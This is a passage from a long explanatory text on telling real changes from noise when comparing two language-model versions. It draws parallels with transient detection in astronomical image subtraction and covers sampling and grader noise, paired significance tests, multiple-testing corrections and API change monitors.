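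$$S_{\text{corr}}=\frac{S}{\sqrt{V_N+V_R+G_N+G_R}}$$

$S_N$ and $S_R$ are the contributions of the new image and the reference to the score, so $S=S_N-S_R$. The first two terms under the root are the variances from photons and electronics, including the extra photon noise of bright sources. The last two come from registration errors. For the new image,

$$G_N=\sigma_x^2\left(\frac{\partial S_N}{\partial x}\right)^2+\sigma_y^2\left(\frac{\partial S_N}{\partial y}\right)^2$$

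where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the typical registration errors in the two directions. The derivatives measure how steeply $S_N$ changes from one pixel to the next. They are close to zero in empty sky and large on the side of a bright star.

Suppose $S$ is 60 at some position and the ordinary noise is 10, which gives a significance of 6. If $S_N$ and $S_R$ both change by 200 per pixel in the $x$ direction and the registration error is 0.1 pixels, each registration term is (0.1 × 200)² = 400. Adding both terms raises the variance from 100 to 900 and the noise from 10 to 30, so the significance falls to 2. A new source would need a score of 150 to reach 5σ there, compared with 50 in empty sky.

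Zackay and his co-authors tested this by adding random registration errors of 0.3 pixels to their simulation. The difference image was full of dipoles, but only new sources exceeded 5σ in $S_{\text{corr}}$. However, $S_{\text{corr}}$ is less sensitive near bright objects, including the bright galaxies where many supernovae appear.

Testing whether a star has moved is more precise. *TRANSLIENT* (2024) extends the method of Zackay and his co-authors to compare a moving source with a stationary one. If motion explains a detection better than a change in brightness, the detection is probably a registration artefact or a star that really moved. The Large Array Survey Telescope uses this test for registration errors and $S_{\text{corr}}$ only for photon noise.

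For language models, a tester should likewise demand stronger evidence on prompts where harmless rewording changes the results a lot. Suppose the pass rate falls by 0.3 on each of two prompts, and sampling noise in the difference is 0.06. The tester rewords both prompts several times. On one, the drop varies by only 0.02 between wordings, so the total noise is 0.063 (√(0.06² + 0.02²)) and the drop is 4.7 times the noise. On the other, the drop varies by 0.2, so the total noise is 0.21 and the drop is only 1.4 times the noise.

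An astronomer can calculate the registration term from the images, but the tester needs extra runs to measure it. The higher threshold can also hide a real regression on a sensitive prompt, so the tester should report such prompts as poorly measured rather than unchanged.

### How many false alarms to expect

Astronomers need a threshold as high as 5σ because they search so many positions. If the blur in one of Rubin's 3.2-billion-pixel images is about four pixels wide, each point of light covers roughly 16 pixels, and the image has about 200 million independent places where noise could be mistaken for a source. The table shows how often Gaussian noise alone would exceed a threshold in either direction in such an image and, for comparison, in a set of 1,000 prompts.

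| Threshold | Chance at one place | False alarms in 200 million places | False alarms in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.27% | 540,000 | 2.7 |
| 4σ | 0.0063% | 12,700 | 0.06 |
| 5σ | 0.000057% | 115 | 0.0006 |

These estimates are idealised and depend heavily on knowing the noise accurately. If the stated noise is 20% too low, the 5σ threshold is really 4σ, and the number of false alarms rises from 115 to 12,700. This 110-fold increase is close to the excess that Slater and his co-authors found.

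The width of the blur matters much less. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues give a median star width of 1.14 arcseconds, or nearly six pixels, for Rubin's first public data. Using that width would roughly halve the counts.

A more serious problem is that noise peaks do not fall neatly into 200 million separate places. The score varies smoothly, so a peak can occur anywhere between them. Slater and colleagues use a formula that allows for this. In an image with $A$ pixels and a bell-shaped PSF of width $\sigma_g$, the number of noise peaks above a threshold $\nu$ is

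$$\frac{A}{\sigma_g^2}\cdot\frac{\nu\,e^{-\nu^2/2}}{2^{5/2}\,\pi^{3/2}}$$

A blur four pixels wide at half its peak height has a $\sigma_g$ of 1.7 pixels. At 5σ, the formula then gives about 650 peaks and as many troughs, or 1,300 false alarms instead of 115.

Artefacts raise the number of false detections further. For the Dark Energy Camera images, the formula predicts about 66 per square degree, but Jones, Slater and colleagues (2017) measured an upper limit of about 450 using images from that camera and prototype Rubin software. Lowering the threshold would make this worse, since artefacts outnumbered real transients by about ten to one at 4σ in the survey that Masci, Laher and colleagues (2017) describe in *The IPAC Image Subtraction and Discovery Pipeline*.

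A tester with 1,000 prompts can use a lower threshold. At 3σ, noise alone would produce fewer than three false alarms, which one person could easily check, while a 5σ threshold would miss many more real regressions. However, the table's figures are calculated for Gaussian noise, and the noise in a handful of pass-or-fail grades is not Gaussian.

### Checking stated errors against real scatter

In *Photometric Uncertainty Correction for Time-Domain Surveys*, Malanchev, Branton and colleagues (2026) used Rubin's second public data release to check the observatory's stated errors. They selected objects that did not seem to vary and that Rubin had measured at least ten times through the same colour filter, so any scatter between an object's measurements should come from error alone. They then computed the reduced chi-squared (squared scatter over squared stated error), which should be 1 if the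 stated errors are right.

On images without subtraction, the average was between 1.7 and 2.3, depending on the filter. The brightest objects had the largest excess, with real scatter up to about five times the stated error. The unaccounted error was about 1% of their brightness, perhaps because of imperfect calibration or PSF models. An extra 1% hardly matters for a faint object with large photon noise, but a star measured with 250,000 photons has photon noise of only 0.2%, so the extra 1% makes its true error about five times as large.

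The stated errors were much closer to correct on difference images, where the average was between 1.20 and 1.38, so the real scatter was about 10 to 17% larger than stated. If this applied to the whole image, a 5σ threshold would really be between 4.3σ and 4.6σ, and the idealised 115 false alarms would become 1,000 to 4,200. The true effect is probably smaller, because the missing error grows with brightness and most of an image is faint or empty.

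The study is less informative about extreme errors, which cause most false alarms. To remove variable objects, Malanchev and colleagues discarded any series of measurements in which one deviated by more than five times the series' typical scatter. This would also have removed many stable objects with a single very bad measurement.

They also warn that their corrected errors are only lower limits for objects that vary, because errors in the PSF or the subtraction may grow with the size of a change, and this growth can't be measured from objects that stay the same. A same-version comparison, in which a tester subtracts two runs of one unchanged model, has a similar limitation. It measures how much the model's answers vary from run to run, but not how accurately the grader would measure a large change.

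## Telling a changed answer from a resampled one

An unchanged model can get a prompt right in one run and wrong in the next, so a flip between an old and a new version may not be caused by the update. Before attributing flips to the update, a tester needs to know how often the old version's answers flip between repeated runs.

### Where the noise comes from

The most familiar source of noise is sampling. At any temperature above zero, a prompt that a version passes with probability $p$ changes between pass and fail across two runs with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 42% for a pass rate of 0.7, 18% for 0.9 and 2% for 0.99, so the noise is concentrated in prompts that the model only sometimes gets right.

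In practice, a model's answers to the same prompt vary even at temperature 0, where they should be identical. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

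The cause is that computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of its additions. A busy server can therefore compute slightly different token scores from a quiet one. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. When the researchers used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, these routines took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that normally took 26.

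Models that reason at length vary more, because a long chain of tokens contains more near-ties. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems. The accuracy of the two models that answered without reasoning first varied by less than 2 points. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the variation on this contest.

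The effect is smaller on larger tests but still there. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions twice with the same command. The grade flipped on 1.3% of questions. When they changed the chips, the number of chips or the serving software, it flipped on 2.4 to 2.8%.

Language-model graders add noise of their own. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four of them compare pairs of answers ten times each, at temperature 0 and with nothing changed between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts from run to run, and the rate across all four graders ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. The changes were concentrated in close calls and mostly averaged out, and no model that Gemini graded went from beating the reference model to losing to it.

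Rerunning a grader does not reveal errors that it makes every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a grader based on Llama 3 8B gave 97.3% of answers the same score in every run, yet its mathematics scores barely correlated with human ratings (0.026). In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable graders, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of pairs in one test and 37% in another, compared with only 2 to 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that graders at temperature 1 agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with each other 76%, and suggests that the choice of grader may harm results more than a grader's randomness.

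### Running the old version twice

A tester can measure the total random noise by running the old version twice on the whole prompt set, grading both runs and subtracting one set of scores from the other. Every difference is noise from sampling, rounding or the grader. If the noise is large, the tester can grade one set of stored answers a second time to see how much the grader contributes.

The two runs should differ in every way that the archive and the new answers will differ, except the version. If the archive comes from last year's chips, the tester should rerun the old version on this year's chips and compare the result with the archive. In the figures of Kübler and colleagues, repeating the run on the same machines would have shown about half as much noise as a change of chips produced. A customer who can no longer run the old version can still compare two archived answers to each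 prompt, but this comparison misses any noise from the change of equipment.

The new version needs a second run too, because it may be noisier or steadier than the old one. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the two versions' pass rates on prompt $i$, and let $F$ stand for the expected number of flips between two single runs. Some algebra gives

$$F_{\text{old,new}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(F_{\text{old,old}}+F_{\text{new,new}}\big)+\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$$

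The flips that noise cannot explain therefore add up to the sum of the squared changes in pass rate.

Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 prompts correctly and the new one 780. The new version gets 60 prompts wrong that the old one got right, and 40 right that the old one got wrong, so 100 have flipped. Two runs of the old version differ on 90 prompts, and so do two runs of the new one. A tester could ask three questions about these results, each requiring a different calculation.

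| Question | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | Flips between versions minus flips within a version | 100 − 90 = 10, which could easily be noise |
| Has the average changed? | Losses minus gains | 60 − 40 = 20, probably a real decline |
| Which prompts changed? | Pass rates on each prompt, from repeated runs | Single runs cannot show this |

The calculation in the top row misses a decline in the average, even though a decline is a change, because it has to allow for changes in every direction. The calculation below it tests for change in only one direction.

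### Has anything changed?

Two announced versions almost always differ. Checking for a difference matters more when no change has been announced, because a same-version comparison is worthless if the provider altered the model between the two runs. In 2025, for example, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

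Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, present, watches for such changes from outside. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed prompt set and turns each answer into an embedding. It then compares the new answers to each prompt, $Y$, with an earlier set, $X$, using the energy distance:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

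$X'$ and $Y'$ are further answers from the same sets. Like the count of excess flips, this measure subtracts the typical difference within the sets from the typical difference between them. If the answers were pass-or-fail grades instead of embeddings, it would equal $2(p-q)^2$, so a gain on one prompt could not cancel a loss on another.

The software runs a permutation test to judge whether the total distance is larger than chance would produce. It pools the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recalculates the distance. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. Testing every few hours at a threshold of 5% will soon produce a false alarm, so the software accumulates evidence across checks with a method that remains valid however many checks it runs.

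In trials on their own server, Leshin and colleagues changed the model's family, its version, the software that ran it or the precision of its numbers. The monitor flagged each of these changes at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, they monitored several companies that offered the same open model, Kimi K2. The developer's own service did not change, while one other provider triggered an alarm at nearly every check. A same-version comparison run through such a provider would be unreliable, or at least very noisy.

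Testers can detect a change with far fewer answers if they can see token probabilities. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with each answer. Suppose a change to the model lowers one token's probability from 0.70 to 0.68. A tester who sees only the chosen tokens would need more than 4,000 answers from each version before the difference reached twice its standard deviation. With log-probabilities, the tester would see the value fall from −0.357 to −0.386, apart from small variations due to batching.

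Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They do this ten times for each of the two models or dates under comparison, average the log-probability of each candidate token and take the mean absolute difference,

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A permutation test then gives the p-value. They tried this on 290 altered copies of five small models, some of which had received only a single step of further training. The statistic was higher for an altered copy than for an unaltered one 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a test using 100 algebra questions. Running this test hourly at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes,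 but could not confirm them because the two providers that replied to their questions declined to give details. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers and two others, describes a method that needs only the returned tokens. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place, because at very low temperatures a small change in either score greatly changes how often each token is returned. If an update raises one of the tied scores by 0.05, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51% at temperature 1, but to 99% at temperature 0.01. The method therefore relies on the same near-ties that make temperature 0 unreliable for a tester. With five such prompts and three answers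 to each, it was about as accurate as log-probability tracking and cost $2.20 a year. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

A tester cannot use any of these methods to determine whether the model has got worse. One more training step hardly changes behaviour, and a detector sensitive enough to pick up that change will flag every release.

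Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, come closer to what a tester needs, because their test looks at a chosen behaviour and tolerates a chosen amount of change. A scoring function gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for toxicity, say. The test then works like a series of bets that the scores of the two versions differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

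$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the scores of the old and new answers and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of which version. If the behaviour has changed by no more than the tolerance, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as it gets there.

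If $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ were always 0.1, the wealth would reach 20 after 32 prompts with no tolerance and after 67 with a tolerance of 0.05. Real scores overlap much more. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models in stages and compared the altered copies with the originals on prompts likely to provoke toxic text. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected the least altered copies almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it detected more strongly altered ones with a few hundred. When they compared each original with itself, fewer than 5% of the tests gave a false alarm.

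They also suggest ways to choose the tolerance. One is to measure how far the unchanged model's scores move when only its sampling settings change, which gave 0.0038 for Llama 3. With that tolerance, the test flagged all five copies they had further trained on unrelated tasks, and all five had become more toxic on average. For translation, they set the tolerance to the difference made by adding examples to the prompt (0.0072). Another model exceeded it in nearly all runs after only 100 prompts, but that model translated better. The test reacts to a change in either direction, so someone still has to check whether the scores rose or fell.

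The test also compares the overall spread of scores, not the score on each prompt. If ten prompts become more toxic and ten others become less so by the same amount, the spread stays the same and the test detects no change. Richter and his co-authors warn that it is not designed for isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave.

### Has the average changed?

In the example, the new version's accuracy is two points lower. If the tester treated the two accuracies as independent measurements, the standard deviation of their difference would be about 1.8 points, and a loss of 2 would mean little. But both versions answered the same prompts, so the hard prompts were hard for both, and most of that variation cancels. The 900 prompts with the same result in both runs say nothing about which version is better. The evidence is in the 100 flips, and if neither version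 is better, each of those is equally likely to go either way. The statistician Quinn McNemar worked out the test in 1947. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains,

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{60-40}{\sqrt{100}}=2.0$$

This is modest evidence. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 60 or more heads 2.8% of the time, and a split at least that uneven in either direction 5.7% of the time. A company that ran the one-sided test on every release would get a false alarm about once in 35 releases.

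The balance of flips matters far more than their number, as Kübler and colleagues show with compressed copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy stored and processed the model's numbers in 8 bits, and 8.7% of its grades flipped. Another used 8 bits only for the model's attention calculations and its working memory of the text, and 9.0% flipped, so counting flips would not separate the two. The first copy's flips were almost evenly balanced, and its accuracy did not fall. In the second, roughly 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right, a drop of 0.8 points that chance would produce less than once in 50,000 tries.

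More runs make the test much stronger when most of the flips are noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the uncertainty into prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently, and data noise, which comes from having picked these questions and not others. For two versions with average scores $A$ and $B$ on a question,

$$\text{Var}[A-B]=\underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}[A-B]\big]}_{\text{data noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}[A-B]\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

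Repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise, which is the variation between answers to the same prompt. Comparing two runs of the same version also measures only this noise, so it cannot show whether a decline would appear on another set of 1,000 prompts. McNemar's test accounts for both prediction noise and the variation from the choice of prompts.

In the example, about 90 of the 100 units of variance are prediction noise, and 10 are data noise. If the tester ran each version ten times on every prompt, the prediction noise would shrink to 9. The standard deviation of the net loss would fall from 10 prompts to about 4.4, raising the $z$ of the same loss of 20 to about 4.6. Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise across many tests and model pairs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if the tester runs each model once and ignores the pairing, a difference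 between two typical models has to reach 11 points to be convincing. With pairing and many runs, 2 to 4 points are enough. These results come from tests of ability, and Wang notes that they may not hold for other kinds of test.

### Which prompts changed?

Even when the average has really declined, many of the individual losses can still come from resampling. The example is exactly consistent with, for instance, 40 prompts falling from a pass rate of 0.75 to 0.25 while the other 960 stayed the same. On average, those 40 prompts would account for only 22.5 of the 60 losses. The other 37.5 would come from prompts whose pass rate had not changed, so a tester who read all 60 lost answers looking for a common cause would mostly be reading noise. The remaining 17.5 affected prompts would not appear among the losses at all.

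Finding the prompts where behaviour has changed takes repeated answers to each one. Suppose the old version answered a prompt correctly nine times out of ten and the new version three times out of ten. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that randomly dividing these 20 answers into two groups of ten would produce a split at least this uneven. Here it is 2%, which would be fair evidence if this were the only prompt. But with 2,000 prompts, a 5% threshold could give up to 100 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the p-value for each prompt must be no higher than 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025.

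| Correct answers out of ten, old → new | Fisher p-value | Passes Bonferroni (0.000025) | Passes false-discovery control (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 → 3 | 0.02 | No | No |
| 10 → 2 | 0.0007 | No | Yes |
| 10 → 1 | 0.0001 | No | Yes |
| 10 → 0 | 0.00001 | Yes | Yes |

With ten answers per version, only a fall from ten to zero would pass the correction. With 30 answers per version, a fall from 27 to 9 would pass easily, but the whole set would need 120,000 answers.

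The table's last column uses a more forgiving rule, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. Bonferroni guards against even one false alarm, while their rule limits the expected share of false alarms among the prompts on the list. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts and $q$ the acceptable share. The $k$ prompts with the smallest p-values then go on the list. If 40 of the 2,000 prompts have p-values of 0.002 or less and the tester accepts 10% false alarms, all 40 qualify. About four of them may be false, which is no great burden for someone who is going to read all 40 anyway. The threshold also depends on how much has changed. A fall from nine to three would qualify only if about 400 prompts had p-values that low.

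A tester who can still run the old version can also save answers by retesting only the suspicious prompts. If 150 prompts look suspicious after ten answers each, collecting twenty fresh answers per prompt from each version takes only 6,000 more answers, and the tester then corrects for 150 tests instead of 2,000. A fall from 18 to 6 out of 20 would pass the corrected threshold. The answers have to be fresh because some of these prompts will have been chosen only because their first answers looked bad by chance.

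Pooling prompts by category can reveal smaller declines. Suppose the pass rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7 on each of 20 prompts about drug doses. With ten answers per version, no single prompt gives useful evidence (a typical p-value is 0.58). Pooled, the correct answers fall from 180 out of 200 to 140, which gives a $z$ of 5. If the 2,000 prompts form 100 such categories, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, and the pooled p-value is far below it. The tester then knows that the new version is worse at drug doses, but can't show the decline on any single prompt. That may be enough to decide whether to release the model.

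The tester should choose the categories before seeing the results and avoid making them too broad. Kübler and colleagues pooled six benchmarks for one compressed model and found no convincing loss (p = 0.21). A test on the worst-hit benchmark, corrected for picking it from six, gave p = 0.014.

Cacioli's study of 2,000 questions is a rare attempt to classify every prompt in two real updates. The clinical method it borrows is called the Reliable Change Index:

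$$\text{RCI}_i=\frac{q_i-p_i}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are each version's share of correct answers in ten tries. $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the noise in their difference, which Cacioli estimated by repeatedly splitting each version's ten answers in half and comparing the halves. A question counts as changed if its index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
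|---|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions with no reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Smallest change that counts | 2 answers in 10 | 2 answers in 10 |

The bottom row is a serious problem. If a version has a 50% chance of passing a question and nothing changes, two sets of ten tries will still differ by two or more answers half the time, and the index would classify each of those differences as reliable. This happens because the index uses one noise figure, averaged over all the questions. Most questions have hardly any noise, since the models always get them right or always get them wrong, so the average is far too low for questions the models pass only some of the time. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification but reports that using separate noise figures for easy and hard questions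 led to even more changes being classified as reliable.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance would produce. For Qwen, the 306 improvements just exceeded the resulting limit of 299, and the 254 deteriorations did not reach it. However, tossing a coin to decide the direction of each of the 560 changes would give almost exactly the same limit. The check therefore probably tested whether improvements outnumbered deteriorations, rather than whether 560 changes were more than noise would produce.

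The sizes of the changes are better evidence. At least half of Qwen's 560 changed questions moved by nine or ten answers out of ten, which noise would cause at most about once in 25,000 questions. So even on a strict reading, about 14% of the 2,000 questions really changed. Llama's total is less certain because its median change was five answers out of ten, which noise can produce up to 4% of the time on a question near 50%.

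The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 gained in economics, law and psychology but lost in physics, while Qwen 3 lost in law and gained in the other three. Pooling by category would have shown both declines, which the averages hid.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with the usual practice of running each version once at temperature 0. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, including 83 that the index counted as unchanged, and missed 179 of the 425 that the index counted as changed. Because the index has faults, these figures measure disagreement between the two methods, not error, but they suggest that one run per version is a poor way to tell whether the answer to an individual prompt has changed.

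A flip is most informative on a prompt whose result never varied before. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on about 12,000 questions at temperature 0.3, and it always passed or always failed 5,604 of them. They recommend dropping such questions because these rarely flip and cost money to run. This is good advice for measuring the average, but not for finding individual regressions. When they tested a copy of the model with 8-bit attention, 1,864 questions flipped, including about 200 that they would have dropped. Some of the 200 may still be noise, because a question with a 95% pass rate has a 60% chance of passing ten times in a row. But a tester who can read only 200 answers should probably start with these.

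## Separating real changes from artefacts, and regressions from other changes

A detection above the threshold can still be an artefact, such as the remains of a badly subtracted star. Masci and colleagues estimated ten artefacts for every real source in the intermediate Palomar Transient Factory, a survey in California, though the ratio sometimes passed a hundred to one. *Automating Discovery and Classification of Transients and Variable Stars* (Bloom, Richards and colleagues, 2011) puts the ratio at roughly a thousand to one for the survey's predecessor, which produced 1 to 1.5 million candidates a night.

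A detection can be real and still not be what the astronomers want. Freeburn, Andreoni and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and Photometric Classification of Extragalactic Transients*, searched three fields in Rubin's first public data for transients outside the Milky Way. They began with 369,644 objects from the difference images and ended with eleven likely supernovae, three of them already known. A draft of the paper lists how many objects remained after each step.

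| Requirement | Objects left |
|---|---|
| Appears in the difference images | 369,644 |
| Has enough detections, and a brightness that changes by more than 10% | 3,038 |
| Is not a known active galaxy (one whose core flickers as matter falls into a black hole) | 3,037 |
| Is not an asteroid | 2,964 |
| Does not coincide with a star or a bright galaxy core | 1,068 |
| Is not at the centre of any other galaxy | 965 |
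| Passes inspection by eye | 11 |

The other 369,633 objects were not all artefacts. The cuts that reduced the count from 3,038 to 965 mostly removed objects that coincided with stars or galaxy cores, many of which really do vary. The first cut removed by far the most objects, and nobody checked each one. At least two of the rejected objects were real transients that other astronomers had already reported. One of them, AT 2024ahzi, which also contaminated Rubin's reference images, had too few detections to pass. Only the final inspection checked directly for bad subtractions, and it also rejected objects that did not visibly brighten or fade over about 30 days.

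### Real–bogus classifiers

No team can look at a million candidates a night, so surveys train a program, which astronomers call a real–bogus classifier, to vet them first. *Performance of Machine-Learned Reliability Scoring for Image Differencing* (Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier that produces the 0-to-1 score in Rubin's alerts. Users choose the score above which they will look at a candidate.

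Bloom and colleagues gave their classifier 28 measurements of each detection, such as its width. Later classifiers use the pixels directly. *Real-bogus classification for the Zwicky Transient Facility using deep learning* (Duev, Mahabal and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network for the survey that succeeded the intermediate Palomar Transient Factory on the same telescope. The network takes three 63-by-63-pixel cut-outs, one each from the new, reference and difference images. The new and reference images help because a residual on top of a bright star means something different from one in empty sky.

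The classifier learns from labelled examples, and Bloom and colleagues discuss three ways to get them. People can label detections by eye, but they disagree about faint ones. Astronomers can add artificial sources to the images, which guarantees that the "real" labels are correct but only helps if the artificial sources look like true ones. They can also use sources that later observations confirmed, but these are only the ones someone already found promising enough to observe again.

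Duev and colleagues used more than 30,000 labelled examples, 55% of them real. On 3,271 test examples, with a score threshold of 0.5, their network missed 1.1% of the real sources and accepted 2.9% of the artefacts. Raising the threshold to 0.65 made both error rates 1.7%. Of 2,633 alerts from real objects on one night in May 2019, the network missed 0.7%, while the survey's previous classifier missed 10.7%.

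The labels were a bigger problem than these figures suggest. In a separate project, volunteers sorted detections using the same three cut-outs. Duev and colleagues rechecked 1,196 detections that both the volunteers and the old classifier had rated as probable artefacts, and found that about 30% were real. Most were variable stars photographed in poor conditions. The volunteers could not have known this, because they did not see how each star's brightness had changed over time.

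A newer method trains a classifier without human labels. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) added 89,570 artificial supernovae to images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. The subtraction software detected 51,550 of them, and these became the "real" examples. The 43,607 detections in the original images became the "artefact" examples, although some were surely real.

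Two networks were trained side by side to reduce the effect of the wrong labels. In each round, each network selects the examples whose labels best fit its own predictions, and the other network learns from those. A real supernova labelled as an artefact tends to fit badly, so it tends to be left out. Nearly all the wrong labels are among the examples labelled as artefacts, so the method discards examples at a different rate in each class.

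People labelled a test set only to check the result. The method classified about 92% of single detections correctly, hardly better than ordinary training on the same data. The gap widened when the researchers deliberately mislabelled more examples. When real-looking sources made up 35% of the supposed artefacts, accuracy fell to 81% with ordinary training and 87% with the method.

### Why a good classifier can give a bad list

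An astronomer who opens a list of candidates cares about purity, the share of them that are real. Let $r$ be the share of real sources that the classifier accepts, $a$ the share of artefacts it accepts, and $k$ the number of artefacts per real source. Then

$$\text{purity}=\frac{r}{r+ka}$$

If the classifier accepts 95% of real sources and 2% of artefacts, and there are ten artefacts per real source, purity is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. With a hundred artefacts per real source, the same classifier's purity falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 2), or 32%.

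This also makes purity on a test set a poor guide to purity in use. Duev's examples contained about 0.8 artefacts per real source, so error rates of 1.7% would give a purity of almost 99%. The same error rates would give 85% at ten artefacts per real source and 37% at a hundred.

One remedy is to require a second detection at the same place in another image. If the two decisions are independent, a real source passes both with probability $r^2$ and an artefact with probability $a^2$. With the figures above, completeness falls from 95% to 90%, and the share of artefacts accepted falls from 2% to 0.04%.

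| Artefacts per real source | One detection | Two, independent | Two, if half the accepted artefacts recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 100 | 32% | 96% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 69% | 8% |

The last column is closer to what can go wrong in practice. A cosmic ray will not hit the same pixel twice, but a bright star that subtracts badly one night will probably do so the next. Bloom and colleagues found that artefacts tended to recur in the same places. Ignoring this recurrence, they calculated that requiring a strict cut and a second detection would raise purity from 6% to 78% but reduce the share of real sources found from 60% to 36%. They chose looser cuts to avoid missing faint events in nearby galaxies.

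Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues classified each object by a majority vote over all its detections, which gave the right label to 304 of 306 test objects. But the test set was favourable, because every object was visible on at least six nights and had about 16 detections on average. In their full data, the vote classified 269,968 objects as real, most of them seen on a single night. Only 1,770 remained after the team required five nights, and that requirement would also have removed any shorter real event.

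### Vetting flips

A list of prompts that the new model version fails also contains artefacts. The extraction rule may have picked up the wrong number, a token limit may have cut off the answer, or the grader may have scored an equally good reply differently. Sampling noise can also produce apparent failures. A tester, or a language model doing the first round of vetting, can check the old and new answers and their grades, much as Duev's network uses three cut-outs.

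People comparing model versions can easily repeat the volunteers' mistake. Someone who sees only one answer from each version cannot tell whether the old version also often gave the "new" answer. Showing them several answers from each version provides that information.

Testers start with fewer false detections per real one than astronomers do. The 60 losses in the earlier example included about 22.5 real ones and 37.5 false ones, or 1.7 false losses for each real one. However, a second detection helps testers much less. The tester can run both versions again and keep only the prompts that show another loss. If the false losses come from prompts that both versions pass half the time, each has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of staying on the list, compared with 2% for an artefact in the astronomical example. A real loss, with a pass rate that fell from 0.75 to 0.25, has a 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% chance.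 The list shrinks to about 13 real losses and 9 false ones, so purity rises from 38% to only 57%, and nearly half the real losses are gone. Collecting ten or twenty fresh answers per prompt works better, because the tester can then compare pass rates.

Repetition won't remove an artefact in the grading itself. If the extraction rule consistently picks out a step number instead of the answer, the same apparent loss will recur in every run. The equivalent in image differencing is a badly subtracted star. The tester has to grade the answer another way, such as by using a second extraction rule or reading it.

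### From pairs of answers to statements

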